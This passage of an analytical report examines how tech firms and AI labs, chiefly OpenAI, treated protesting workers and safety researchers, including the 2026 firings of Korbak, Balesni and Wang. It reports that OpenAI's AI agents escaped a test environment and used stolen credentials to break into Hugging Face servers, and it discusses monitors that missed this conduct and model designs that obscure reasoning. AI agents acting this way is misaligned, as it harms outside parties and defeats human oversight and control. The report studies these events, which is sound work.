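The table compares the actions for which there is at least some information about both participants and dismissals.

| Action | Took part | Fired |
|---|---|---|
| Google petition on Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 | None known |
| Google walkout, 2018 | More than 20,000 | None known |
| Amazon climate statements, January 2020 | Hundreds | Two organizers, three months later |
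| SpaceX open letter, 2022 | About 400 | Eight, including authors |
| Google sit-ins, 2024 | Unknown; nine arrested | 28 to about 50 |
| Microsoft vigil, 2024 | A crowd | Two organizers |

Amazon and Microsoft each fired two protest leaders and apparently kept nearly all the other participants. Organizers are more exposed than attendees because they send the invitations, argue with security and talk to reporters. Collective Action in Tech, a project run by people active in the movement, warns that employees who speak to the media for a campaign are particularly exposed to reprisals.

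After the sit-ins, by contrast, Google fired several times as many people as the police arrested, and some of those it disciplined had not taken part. It is easier to fire all the participants in a protest of a few dozen people than in one of thousands. Google had about 100,000 employees in 2018, and firing everyone who joined the walkout would have removed a fifth of them.

The lack of known dismissals after the walkout doesn't prove that ordinary participants were safe from retaliation. If managers had quietly lowered the performance ratings of one participant in every hundred, about 200 people would have been affected, and few of their cases would have been reported in the press. Two of the seven organizers publicly claimed retaliation, but this rate is hard to compare with the rate among ordinary participants because reporters were following the organizers closely.

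### Did employers become harsher?

Google appears to have become less tolerant of worker protests after 2018. That year it gave up a military contract that employees had petitioned against, and it is not known to have fired anyone over the petition. In 2024 it kept another contract that workers were protesting and fired dozens of them. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, attributes the declining success of protests partly to more retaliation and partly to contract clauses that prevent companies from cancelling because of worker pressure.

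But employees' tactics also changed, from signing a petition in 2018 to occupying offices in 2024. Employers' responses look milder when only petitions are compared, since Microsoft seems to have tolerated its employees' petition in 2024. In July 2026 union leaders gave Google's chief executive a petition with 4,500 signatures asking for protection from layoffs, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). No reprisals for it are known.

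The value of the contracts may also matter. Project Nimbus was worth more than 100 times as much as Project Maven, although Maven was widely seen as a trial run for a $10 billion defense contract. If the dependence hypothesis is right and employers retaliate more when they depend on the practice employees object to, Google had more reason to resist in 2024, even if its attitude to protest had not changed.

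Employers may also have come to see protests over ethics as the start of a union drive. Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025), in *Unlikely Organizers*, found that social activism at a technology company made labor activism there more likely six months to a year later. They argue that protesting together builds solidarity among employees and creates conflict with management. Managers who have noticed this pattern have a reason to react more strongly to the next petition, whatever its subject.

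The legal risk for employers of firing protesters may be falling. Labor Relations Update (2026) reports that the NLRB's general counsel, who directs its prosecutions, wants the Board to overturn a 2024 decision on which protests are protected. Under that decision, a protest is protected if at least one of its aims is to improve working conditions.

### Disruption, leaks and contracts

In 2018, the Maven petitioners and the nine engineers apparently kept their jobs even though they put far more than $9 million of future business at risk. In nearly all the later dismissals, the employer cited something other than the workers' demands. Google cited access to documents in 2019 and physical disruption in 2024, Amazon cited breaches of its policies, Apple cited deleted files and confidential information, and Microsoft cited an unauthorized event.

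Employers may tolerate objections and punish only misconduct, or they may want to remove an organizer for other reasons and wait for a breach they can cite. Both explanations may be partly true. Breaches are easy to find because organizing often involves reading internal documents, contacting many colleagues at once and talking to outsiders. The Amazon case offers a rough version of Hirsch's test, since hundreds of employees knowingly broke the rule on public comments and Amazon later fired two leaders. Amazon could answer that those two had broken its rules repeatedly, and judging that answer would require the disciplinary records of everyone else who spoke out.

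Disruption seems to raise the risk. Abdalla asked current and recent Google and Microsoft employees who had taken part in such actions to rank 37 tactics by risk and impact. They rated strikes and disruptive workplace protests as both the riskiest and the most effective kinds of protest. Only five people completed a full set of rankings, and these reflect their opinions about risk rather than how often people lost their jobs. Abdalla also favors more radical tactics.

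### Reassignment and other quiet sanctions

Among these cases, Whittaker and Stapleton made the clearest allegations of a changed role. At SpaceX, some of the fired engineers also alleged that coworkers had made harassing comments that mimicked Musk's posts. Dismissals greatly outnumber allegations of either kind, whereas broad workplace surveys find that shunning is several times as common as dismissal.

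This is probably because dismissals are easier for newspapers to report. A dismissal has a date, the company usually issues a statement, and the person is free to talk. Someone who has lost a project but kept her job has good reason to stay quiet. These cases therefore can't show how often technology companies marginalize organizers, and the true number is probably much higher than two.

### What the datasets record

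Researchers have compiled lists of technology-worker actions, which would be a better basis for estimating risk than a few famous disputes. Collective Action in Tech's archive has about 500 entries, which its creators found mainly by searching news articles for words such as "petition" and "strike". Boag and colleagues classified 150 actions from it that concerned ethics. Nearly half (73) were letters or petitions, while 13 were assemblies and 11 were protest strikes. Letters and petitions were the most common kind of protest but rarely appear among the famous dismissals, which suggests that the famous cases exaggerate the danger of signing one.

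Abdalla searched US newspapers up to March 2025 and found 153 actions at Google and Microsoft, including actions by individuals. Anonymous leaks and quiet internal protests such as petitions each made up 22 percent, and lawsuits against the employer made up 16 percent. Only about 40 percent of the actions also appear in the archive, so both sources must miss many. Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and then declined, which could mean that crackdowns were working or just that newspapers had lost interest.

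Both studies classify what workers did but not how employers responded, so nobody can use them to calculate what share of petitions led to a dismissal or to compare organizers with signatories. Press reports would help identify dismissals but would miss quieter sanctions and protests that employees called off because they had seen what happened to an earlier organizer.

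## What sanctions have safety staff at frontier AI labs faced after raising concerns?

Since 2024, OpenAI has dismissed at least five people who worked on safety and had pushed the company to be more careful. It says it had other reasons in every case, and no court is known to have ruled on any of the dismissals. Until May 2024, it could also threaten the equity of people who left without promising not to criticize it. The publicly known cases are few, and most involve OpenAI, so they can't show how often AI labs punish safety staff.

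### OpenAI's exit agreements

Former employees can normally criticize a company more safely than current ones, since it can no longer demote or dismiss them. OpenAI's exit agreements took away much of that safety. The company asked departing employees to sign a "general release" in which they promised never to disparage it. The agreement was confidential, so people who signed couldn't explain their silence. Those who didn't sign within sixty days risked losing their vested equity, which is pay they had already earned. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from the yearly sales where they could sell their equity.

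Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company. Sayidali and colleagues estimate that he risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing. After the press reported the terms, OpenAI told former employees that it had not canceled anyone's vested equity, would not do so, and would not enforce the non-disparagement promise. Sam Altman said he had not known about the equity provision and was embarrassed by it.

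OpenAI can therefore say that it never punished anyone this way. But the threat could have kept people quiet without the company carrying it out, and people who keep quiet aren't counted in retaliation rates. The agreement also doesn't fit the three-part definition of retaliation, because it covered everyone who left, including people who had never objected to anything.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner

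Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. By his account, he wrote a memo warning that the company protected its secrets poorly, and human resources reprimanded him after he shared it with board members. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for leaking information.

Aschenbrenner claims OpenAI told him the security memo was why this was "a firing and not a warning", according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*. The same post says the official reason was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier. Aschenbrenner says the document was benign and that he sent it to only three people, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026).

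If the company did say that about the memo, then the memo clearly contributed to Aschenbrenner's firing, because an employee who had shared the same document without writing a memo would have got only a warning. OpenAI might argue that a second offense deserves a harsher penalty, but his earlier reprimand was for telling the board about a risk, so his protest would still be part of the reason he lost his job. However, Aschenbrenner is the only public source for what the company told him, and OpenAI has since said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

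### The executive who opposed "adult mode"

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to the planned launch of an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. She had warned that the feature would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation weren't effective enough, according to *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a press release from the advocacy group Demand Progress that cites The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI said it had fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised. She denies the accusation.

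Most of the technology companies described earlier cited something the employee had done with documents or during a protest as their reason. OpenAI's reason here has no obvious connection with how the executive objected to the launch, so there is no need to ask the usual question of whether the breach was part of the protest. An employee who complains of discrimination is also entitled to a fair hearing, even if the person he accuses has just raised a safety concern.

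The dates would help a lot. If the man complained before she opposed the launch, her opposition can't have prompted his complaint, though it might still have made the company deal with her more severely. It would also help to know who investigated, whether that person answered to anyone who wanted the launch, and how OpenAI handled similar complaints against other executives. Sayidali and colleagues write that almost no one can prove her firing was retaliation, but without those facts an outsider can't rule it out either.

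### Korbak, Balesni and Wang

The best-documented case began with a security failure that OpenAI revealed in July 2026. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let the nonprofit evaluator METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate the incident for six days, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In a September letter to OpenAI, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, objected that the investigators were "hand-picked" and had worked under supervision.

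Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact inside OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Both studied monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety can catch up, and a petition by lab employees later popularized it.

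On September 1, The Information published an article about a technique behind Astra, a new OpenAI model. The technique was said to improve performance while making the model's reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI reportedly treated the article as a possible leak and started looking for the source.

The Wall Street Journal's reporting, which Free Press Journal summarizes, is the main public account of what happened next. OpenAI's security team called the three into meetings in September, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that the security team found their chats with Greenblatt used disappearing messages.

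OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni on October 1. Korbak said that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building, and that the company told him the reason only verbally. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quote the posts in which each of them described the reason they heard. The three gave their side at greater length in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter of October 8 to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies.

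| Researcher | Reason given, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations, with a hint that he had leaked company secrets | He kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details from what he shared, and discussed the work with board members and top executives |
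| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it. She opened the email by accident and told the executive within minutes |

In the letter, they also denied being the source of the article about Astra. Balesni had been working on an agreement between companies to limit designs that make models harder to monitor, and they wrote that the article had undermined this work. They had also heard rumors inside the company about a shared board-level memo, which they said OpenAI had never raised with them. The letter came out about two weeks before the reports about Signal and doesn't mention phones or Greenblatt. Constantin reports that the three have separately said they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI.

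### What OpenAI says

OpenAI first said an investigation had confirmed that three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). On October 9 it replied to their letter, calling their actions a breach of trust and denying that the firings were about "safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

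OpenAI has not publicly described any of these violations in detail. It may have good reasons, such as privacy, the risk of a lawsuit, or not wanting to confirm which design details are genuine. But if Korbak is right that nobody told him what he had said to METR that was wrong, or when he had said it, those reasons don't explain why OpenAI would withhold the details from the people it dismissed.

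CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) also quotes OpenAI as saying that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Yet OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations, one of which was to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. The company's rules could have been clear about confidential documents but not about outside partners, in which case it matters a great deal which rules each of the three broke.

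Twenty House Democrats, led by Casar, asked Altman in a letter dated October 29 what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered that grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and requested a promise that it would not fire employees who share safety information. OpenAI's answers were due on November 13, but it isn't clear whether the company replied.

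### Was it retaliation?

Retaliation requires a protest, a harm, and a causal link between them. Dismissal is a harm, and there was probably a protest, because The Wall Street Journal describes the three as having campaigned inside OpenAI to keep the workings of AI systems open to outside scrutiny. Balesni says OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. But none of them has publicly named a particular objection that angered management, so it is harder to say what the dismissals would have been retaliation for.

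The researchers' own account doesn't fit the House Democrats' label of "apparent whistleblowers" very well. If they only did their jobs and shared nothing confidential, they didn't disclose any wrongdoing to outsiders, though they could still have suffered retaliation for what they argued inside the company. If they did pass on design details because they thought outsiders ought to know, they might be whistleblowers, but they would also have broken the rules OpenAI accuses them of breaking, and the law might not help them. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI, who knows of no law that protects disclosures to private safety organizations and thinks there probably shouldn't be one.

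The dispute is therefore mostly about whether OpenAI would have dismissed three employees who had not raised concerns but whose phones and inboxes looked the same. Some of the known facts fit OpenAI's explanation: the phone checks reportedly followed a newspaper article, not a protest, and a company that thinks someone has leaked its model designs will naturally look for the source. Other facts fit the researchers' explanation. OpenAI dismissed them on the same day for what they describe as three different reasons, and Wang's has nothing to do with outside contacts.

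Several kinds of evidence could settle the matter:

- **The rules in force that summer.** The researchers say OpenAI was writing its policies on the Hugging Face investigation as it went along. Dated copies would show what the rules were when they talked to METR.
- **The messages.** Automatic deletion means that OpenAI may be unable to prove a leak and the researchers may be unable to disprove one. METR may have its own records, but it declined to comment.
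- **Approvals.** Balesni's managers, and the board members he says he consulted, could confirm or deny that they knew what he was sharing.
- **IT records.** These should show when Wang asked to lose access to the inbox, when she opened the email and how soon she reported it. This is probably the easiest part of the whole dispute to check.
- **How the security team chose whose phones to inspect.** It might have started with everyone who knew the details in the article, or with people who were already known as critics.
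- **What happened to others.** An engineer who discusses work with a friend at a rival lab over Signal is a fair comparison for Korbak and Balesni. A recruiter who opens the wrong email is one for Wang.

I would give the last item the most weight because only it bears directly on how OpenAI treats people who break the same rules but don't campaign for anything. The answer could also differ among the three, since a company can have a good case against one employee and use the occasion to get rid of another.

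The researchers also complain that the firings have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. That complaint doesn't depend on OpenAI's motive. Even if all three broke serious rules, employees who can't find out what the rules were or what the three did still have reason to avoid outside evaluators, and OpenAI has promised those evaluators more access.

### When collaboration looks like a leak

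A safety researcher who works with an outside evaluator has to share information about her lab, while an ordinary engineer can do most of her job without telling outsiders anything. Suppose a lab asks the researcher to help an outside group find out why a monitoring system missed an agent's misconduct. The group asks why the agent's reasoning was so hard to read. The reason is that the company changed the model's design, which the investigators need to know but which is also a trade secret.

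Her manager has approved the collaboration, but probably not that sentence. She has to decide within minutes, perhaps during a call, whether his approval covers it, and if she refuses to answer she may look as if she is hiding something. A security officer who reads her notes two months later will see that she gave a confidential detail to an outsider, which is accurate, but it is also accurate that she was working on an approved collaboration.

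AI safety is a small field in which people move between labs, government bodies and nonprofits. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang at the UK AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The three had also started a position paper with people from across the industry. Their outside contacts likely included friends and former colleagues. A Signal chat between friends can move from dinner plans to model evaluations without anyone deciding to discuss work. People often turn on disappearing messages for privacy, but to an investigator the setting looks like a way to destroy evidence.

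A leak inquiry can also catch safety staff more often than other employees even if nobody wants to punish them. Suppose 1,000 employees, including 50 safety researchers, know about a new model design. After a leak, the security team examines the phones of everyone who often messages people at other AI organizations, which includes 45 of the safety researchers and 30 of the other 950 employees. The same share of each group examined, one in five, broke a confidentiality rule, so the company fires nine safety researchers and six others. Safety researchers make up 5 percent of those who knew about the design but 60 percent of those fired.

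Labs have secrets worth guarding. Within days of the researchers' letter, an OpenAI engineer was accused of bugging an executive meeting room, which the engineer denies. Promising evaluators access also does not entitle every employee to decide what the evaluators should see. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, Koch (2026) argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for sharing it. That would be a contradiction only if the three people reportedly fired had shared what OpenAI agreed to share, which is disputed.

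A lab could reduce the risk for both sides by writing down, before an investigation starts, which subjects staff may discuss with the evaluator and which channels they should use. It could also name someone who can answer questions the same day. A researcher who followed those rules would have a record to show, and it would be harder for one who ignored them to claim that she was only doing her job.

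### Other labs and less visible cases

We can't tell from these cases whether OpenAI treats its safety staff worse than other labs do. It may have had more staff who were willing to object in public, or more reporters following it. A lab that settles quietly with a critic, or moves her to work nobody hears about, would not appear in the record. The closest parallel at another lab is Google's dismissal of Margaret Mitchell in 2021, described earlier, since Google also accused her of moving confidential material out of the company.

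The public sometimes learns of a warning without learning what happened to the employees who gave it. The House Democrats' letter, citing The New York Times, says that months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The warning was rejected, but nothing in the letter suggests that the two employees suffered for giving it. Demand Progress cites a Reuters report that Meta employees warned that Mark Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls for the company's chatbots. If some of these employees later got a poor appraisal or lost a project, the public would probably never know.

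In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy, and that it had done so after the press exposed its exit agreements. A published policy shows what a lab promises but not how its managers behave, and OpenAI also has the most known disputes.

A confidential survey of staff at several labs could find the quieter cases, if enough people answered. If 100 safety employees had raised a concern and 22 of them said they were punished for it, the same rate as in the 2008 Australian study, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to compare labs as a group with other employers, but hardly enough to compare one lab with another. The survey would also have to include former staff, since a survey of current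 staff would miss all five of the dismissed employees described here.

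## How have AI labs received collective action by staff, and who lost influence?

The largest staff letter of 2026 asked the US government to act. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and some of their leaders signed it. Labs have conceded less to employees who asked for changes to the labs' own rules or contracts. No one is publicly known to have been dismissed for signing these letters. Several safety teams at OpenAI lost resources or independence, but the evidence doesn't establish that management meant this as punishment.

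### Letters that asked the labs to change

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the Right to Warn letter. It asked AI companies to do four things:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and stop retaliating against critics
- let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- support a culture of open criticism
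- not retaliate against people who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed

The last request was the hardest for a company to accept, because employees could judge for themselves that the other channels had failed.

Three prominent AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, backed the letter, according to the New York Post (2024). OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", the NZ Herald reported, but it did not commit to the four requests. It had already promised, after press reports, to remove some of the harshest terms from its exit agreements, so little of that change can be attributed to the letter.

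Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the group's specific allegations thin, but noted that the signatories' agreements with the company might have stopped them from saying more.

The letter provides little evidence of how OpenAI treats critics on its staff. The four signatories who still worked there signed anonymously, so the company could not punish them without first identifying them. The only person who signed by name while employed at a lab worked at Google DeepMind.

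In May 2024 nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees, about 5 percent of the lab, asked its leaders in an internal letter to end contracts with military organizations, Time reported that August. They wanted the lab to investigate whether armed forces were using its technology, cut off any that were, and create a body to prevent such use in future. Google replied that its cloud contract with the Israeli government wasn't aimed at sensitive military work. One signatory told Time that leaders had given no meaningful response.

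In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments. Two months later the Financial Times reported that about 300 of DeepMind's roughly 2,000 UK staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, and that at least five people had resigned. The signatories of the 2024 letter apparently kept their jobs but did not persuade Google.

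In February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees, some of them anonymous, signed another letter about military work, *We Will Not Be Divided*. It asked their leaders to refuse, as Anthropic had, to let the US military use their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Within days, OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon. Sam Altman said the contract respected both limits, but critics thought its wording was too loose. The leaders said they agreed with the employees' principle, but they decided what it allowed without the employees.

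### Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) came out in late July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It warns that automated AI research could make progress too fast for people to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing that research.

The AI staff's appeal to the US for a way to pace AI has 1,171 signatories, including Dario Amodei (Anthropic's chief executive), several other Anthropic co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed it, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). Meta declined to comment and Google didn't immediately respond, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026).

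| Letter | Signatories | Who it asked to act | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to Warn, 2024 | 13 current and former staff | AI companies | OpenAI welcomed debate but made no commitment to the requests |
| Google DeepMind letter, 2024 | Nearly 200 | The lab's leaders | Contracts continued |
| *We Will Not Be Divided*, 2026 | Hundreds at Google and OpenAI | The two companies' leaders | OpenAI signed a contract that it said kept to the limits |
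| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | 1,171, including senior leaders | The US government | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

Labs responded most warmly to *Pacing the Frontier*, the letter that asked the least of them. It doesn't ask any company to pause or slow down, so a lab could endorse it and keep training models. OpenAI told reporters that on August 28, a month after the letter, it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

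### What a letter shows when the boss signs it too

In Burris's terms, an employee who signs a letter alongside her chief executive is challenging the government but supporting her employer. Any employee who refused to sign because she thought slowing down was a mistake may have taken a greater social risk at Anthropic that week than those who signed.

The lack of reprisals after a letter reveals little about whether a lab punishes dissent, especially if the chief executive signed the letter. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a lab punishes dissent. A lab that does would fire someone after 60 percent of letters that attack its plans, but after only 1 percent of letters that its chief executive has signed. A tolerant lab would never fire anyone over a letter. If nobody loses a job, the outsider should lower her estimate from 50 percent to about 29 after a letter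 attacking the lab's plans, but only to 49.7 after one the chief executive signed.

The letter could still help employees later. A junior researcher who wants to delay a project can now point out that OpenAI's chief scientist has publicly said the world may need the option to buy time. Several signatories added personal comments that went further than the statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, described a "deadly race" that no company was willing to leave on its own. How his managers treat him afterwards would be better evidence of tolerance than how they treat people who only signed. Agreeing with the letter didn't guarantee anyone's job. OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, who had coined the term "pacing", two months later, though it says it had other reasons.

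Despite agreeing on the letter, people at the labs disagreed about what labs should do now. By November, staff and executives at OpenAI and Anthropic were split over how fast to develop AI and whether people could keep control of it. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026) attributes this to an Axios report based on more than 20 interviews. Some interviewees wanted to pause training new models.

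A somewhat better test of tolerance came in September, when two Anthropic employees publicly criticized their employer under their own names. After a colleague, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused AI companies of recklessness, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, agreed with part of what Coxon said. According to Nolan, Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, also posted in support. In late November, The New Voice of Ukraine still described Hubinger as head of alignment science.

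But both men run teams, and Marks wrote that the most senior employees were the most worried. Amodei then called for the industry to slow down. The critics and their bosses agreed at least on the size of the danger. A junior employee who publicly opposed a particular release would be a harder test of whether labs tolerate dissent.

### The computing power promised to Superalignment

A lab can also weaken a safety team without punishing any individual, for example by giving it too little computing power. The team can then run fewer experiments, so it has less evidence to present when the company decides what to release.

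In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team and promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to the problem the team was working on. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities, and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute". That month Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people, that the team never came close to receiving 20 percent and that leaders repeatedly turned down its requests.

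The promise was smaller and vaguer than it sounds. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, it owed the team 20 units over four years. The team lasted about ten months, so at an even rate it should have received about 4 units. But OpenAI had not promised an even rate, and could have left most of the 20 units until the last year. If the company's total had grown to 500 units by then, 20 units would have been 4 percent of it.

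The refusals may have been due to a shortage of chips rather than retaliation. ChatGPT had become very popular, chips were scarce, and product teams probably didn't get everything they asked for either. But leaders may also have held back chips because they disliked what the team's heads were saying. Sutskever had voted with the board to remove Altman in November 2023, so it would help to know whether refusals became more common after that. If the team was short of chips from the start, the cause was more likely OpenAI's priorities than revenge. It would also help to know how often other research teams' requests were refused.

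Either way, the team had less influence than OpenAI's announcement implied.

### Four reorganizations

OpenAI has since broken up or merged other groups that worked on safety or the company's mission, though each change has a plausible innocent explanation.

| Date | Change | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI dissolved Superalignment | Both leaders had left, and OpenAI said it would spread the work across its research teams |
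| October 2024 | OpenAI disbanded the AGI Readiness group, which advised on preparing for highly capable AI | Its leader, Miles Brundage, had decided to leave |
| February 2026 | OpenAI disbanded the small Mission Alignment team | OpenAI called it a routine reorganization |
| July 2026 | OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one leader | Safety staff would work more closely with the people who build the models |

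The broadest change came in July 2026, when Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain temporarily replaced Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, who was leaving. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety teams under a research leader.

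A merger like this could raise or lower safety staff's influence. They may hear about a new model earlier, and their boss has authority over the people building it. But she also has to deliver research results. If she decides an objection isn't worth a delay, it may never reach the chief executive, whereas a separate head of safety could have taken it to him directly.

The clearest evidence that safety staff had influence after the merger came in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Jain said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. OpenAI would probably not have done this if it ignored its safety staff. However, the decision came two months after the Hugging Face breach, while politicians and the press were watching closely, so it may not show how much influence the same objection would have under less scrutiny.

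Fast-growing companies reorganize often, so four reorganizations in just over two years may not mean that OpenAI treated its safety teams worse than its other teams. That comparison would require data on how often OpenAI broke up other teams, and on whether the people it moved kept their budgets and their access to decisions.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The two OpenAI employees emailed executives before the breach to warn them about poor monitoring. The executives replied that testing had to keep to the release schedule, and the two employees said the company added no security protocols. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) carries the report by The New York Times, which had seen the messages.

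According to Yang's (2026) Chinese summary of the Times report for DoNews, OpenAI's spokesman answered that the company takes every safety concern seriously, has internal channels for reporting concerns and has slowed some of its AI work. Constantin reports that the company had not mentioned the warnings in its August 31 reply to questions from Congressman Greg Casar.

The reply that the Times described was about the schedule and didn't address whether the monitoring was good enough. That weakens the executives' best defense, which is that they couldn't have known which warnings to heed. If they got 50 warnings a year, and acting on each would delay a release by a week, they couldn't act on all of them, and after a disaster reporters would find the one that came true.

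The warning also looks well founded in retrospect. In October, OpenAI said it had run its new monitors on a replay of the breach and that they flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. The test favored the monitors because the company already knew what had gone wrong, but it still suggests that better monitoring could have given people time to stop the agents.

Giving these two employees more influence might not have been enough. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company also missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

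One rejected warning doesn't show that the two employees lost influence. Their treatment after the breach, which proved their concern reasonable, would be better evidence. A company that had learned from the breach would presumably ask them to help redesign the tests. If their managers instead stopped consulting them, perhaps because their emails had become embarrassing, that would be informal marginalization.

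In spring 2024, some members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressured to rush their tests of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date, according to three people who spoke to The Washington Post anonymously for fear of retaliation. Before testing began, the company had invited staff to a party celebrating the product, according to the Sun Journal's copy of the article. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

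### What people said when they resigned

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people across most tasks. By that August, he said, only about 16 remained. He described the departures as people "individually giving up" rather than a coordinated protest. His figures are an outsider's estimate, and he is a prominent critic of the company. If he is right, though, OpenAI lost nearly half the staff most likely to object to its plans, and it didn't have to dismiss most of those who left.

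Those who resigned described different problems. Leike said he lacked resources and had lost the argument over priorities. Brundage, who left that October, wanted more freedom to publish than the company gave him. According to Fortune (2024), he also said his remaining staff would move to other teams but did not explain how.

Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had worked on training models, not on safety. He had previously worked at OpenAI, and he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He believed people at Anthropic understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first". More influence inside one company might not have satisfied him, because his complaint was about competition between companies.

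Lack of access does less to explain David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI the following month. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic, he argued that the company's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, and that its practice of releasing products and fixing problems as they appear "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between his departure and the dismissal of the three researchers two days before his essay appeared.

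Robinson's account suggests that an employee can have an official part in every major launch and still feel unable to change how the company launches products. The staff who describe a model's risks in a safety report may not be the ones who decide its release date.

None of this shows that safety staff leave OpenAI faster than their colleagues do. Robinson wrote that after three and a half years he was one of the longest-serving employees at the company. Much of that must be due to its rapid growth, but departures may have contributed too. Without turnover figures for the other research teams, we cannot tell how many of Kokotajlo's 14 departed colleagues gave up on safety at OpenAI and how many just took another job.
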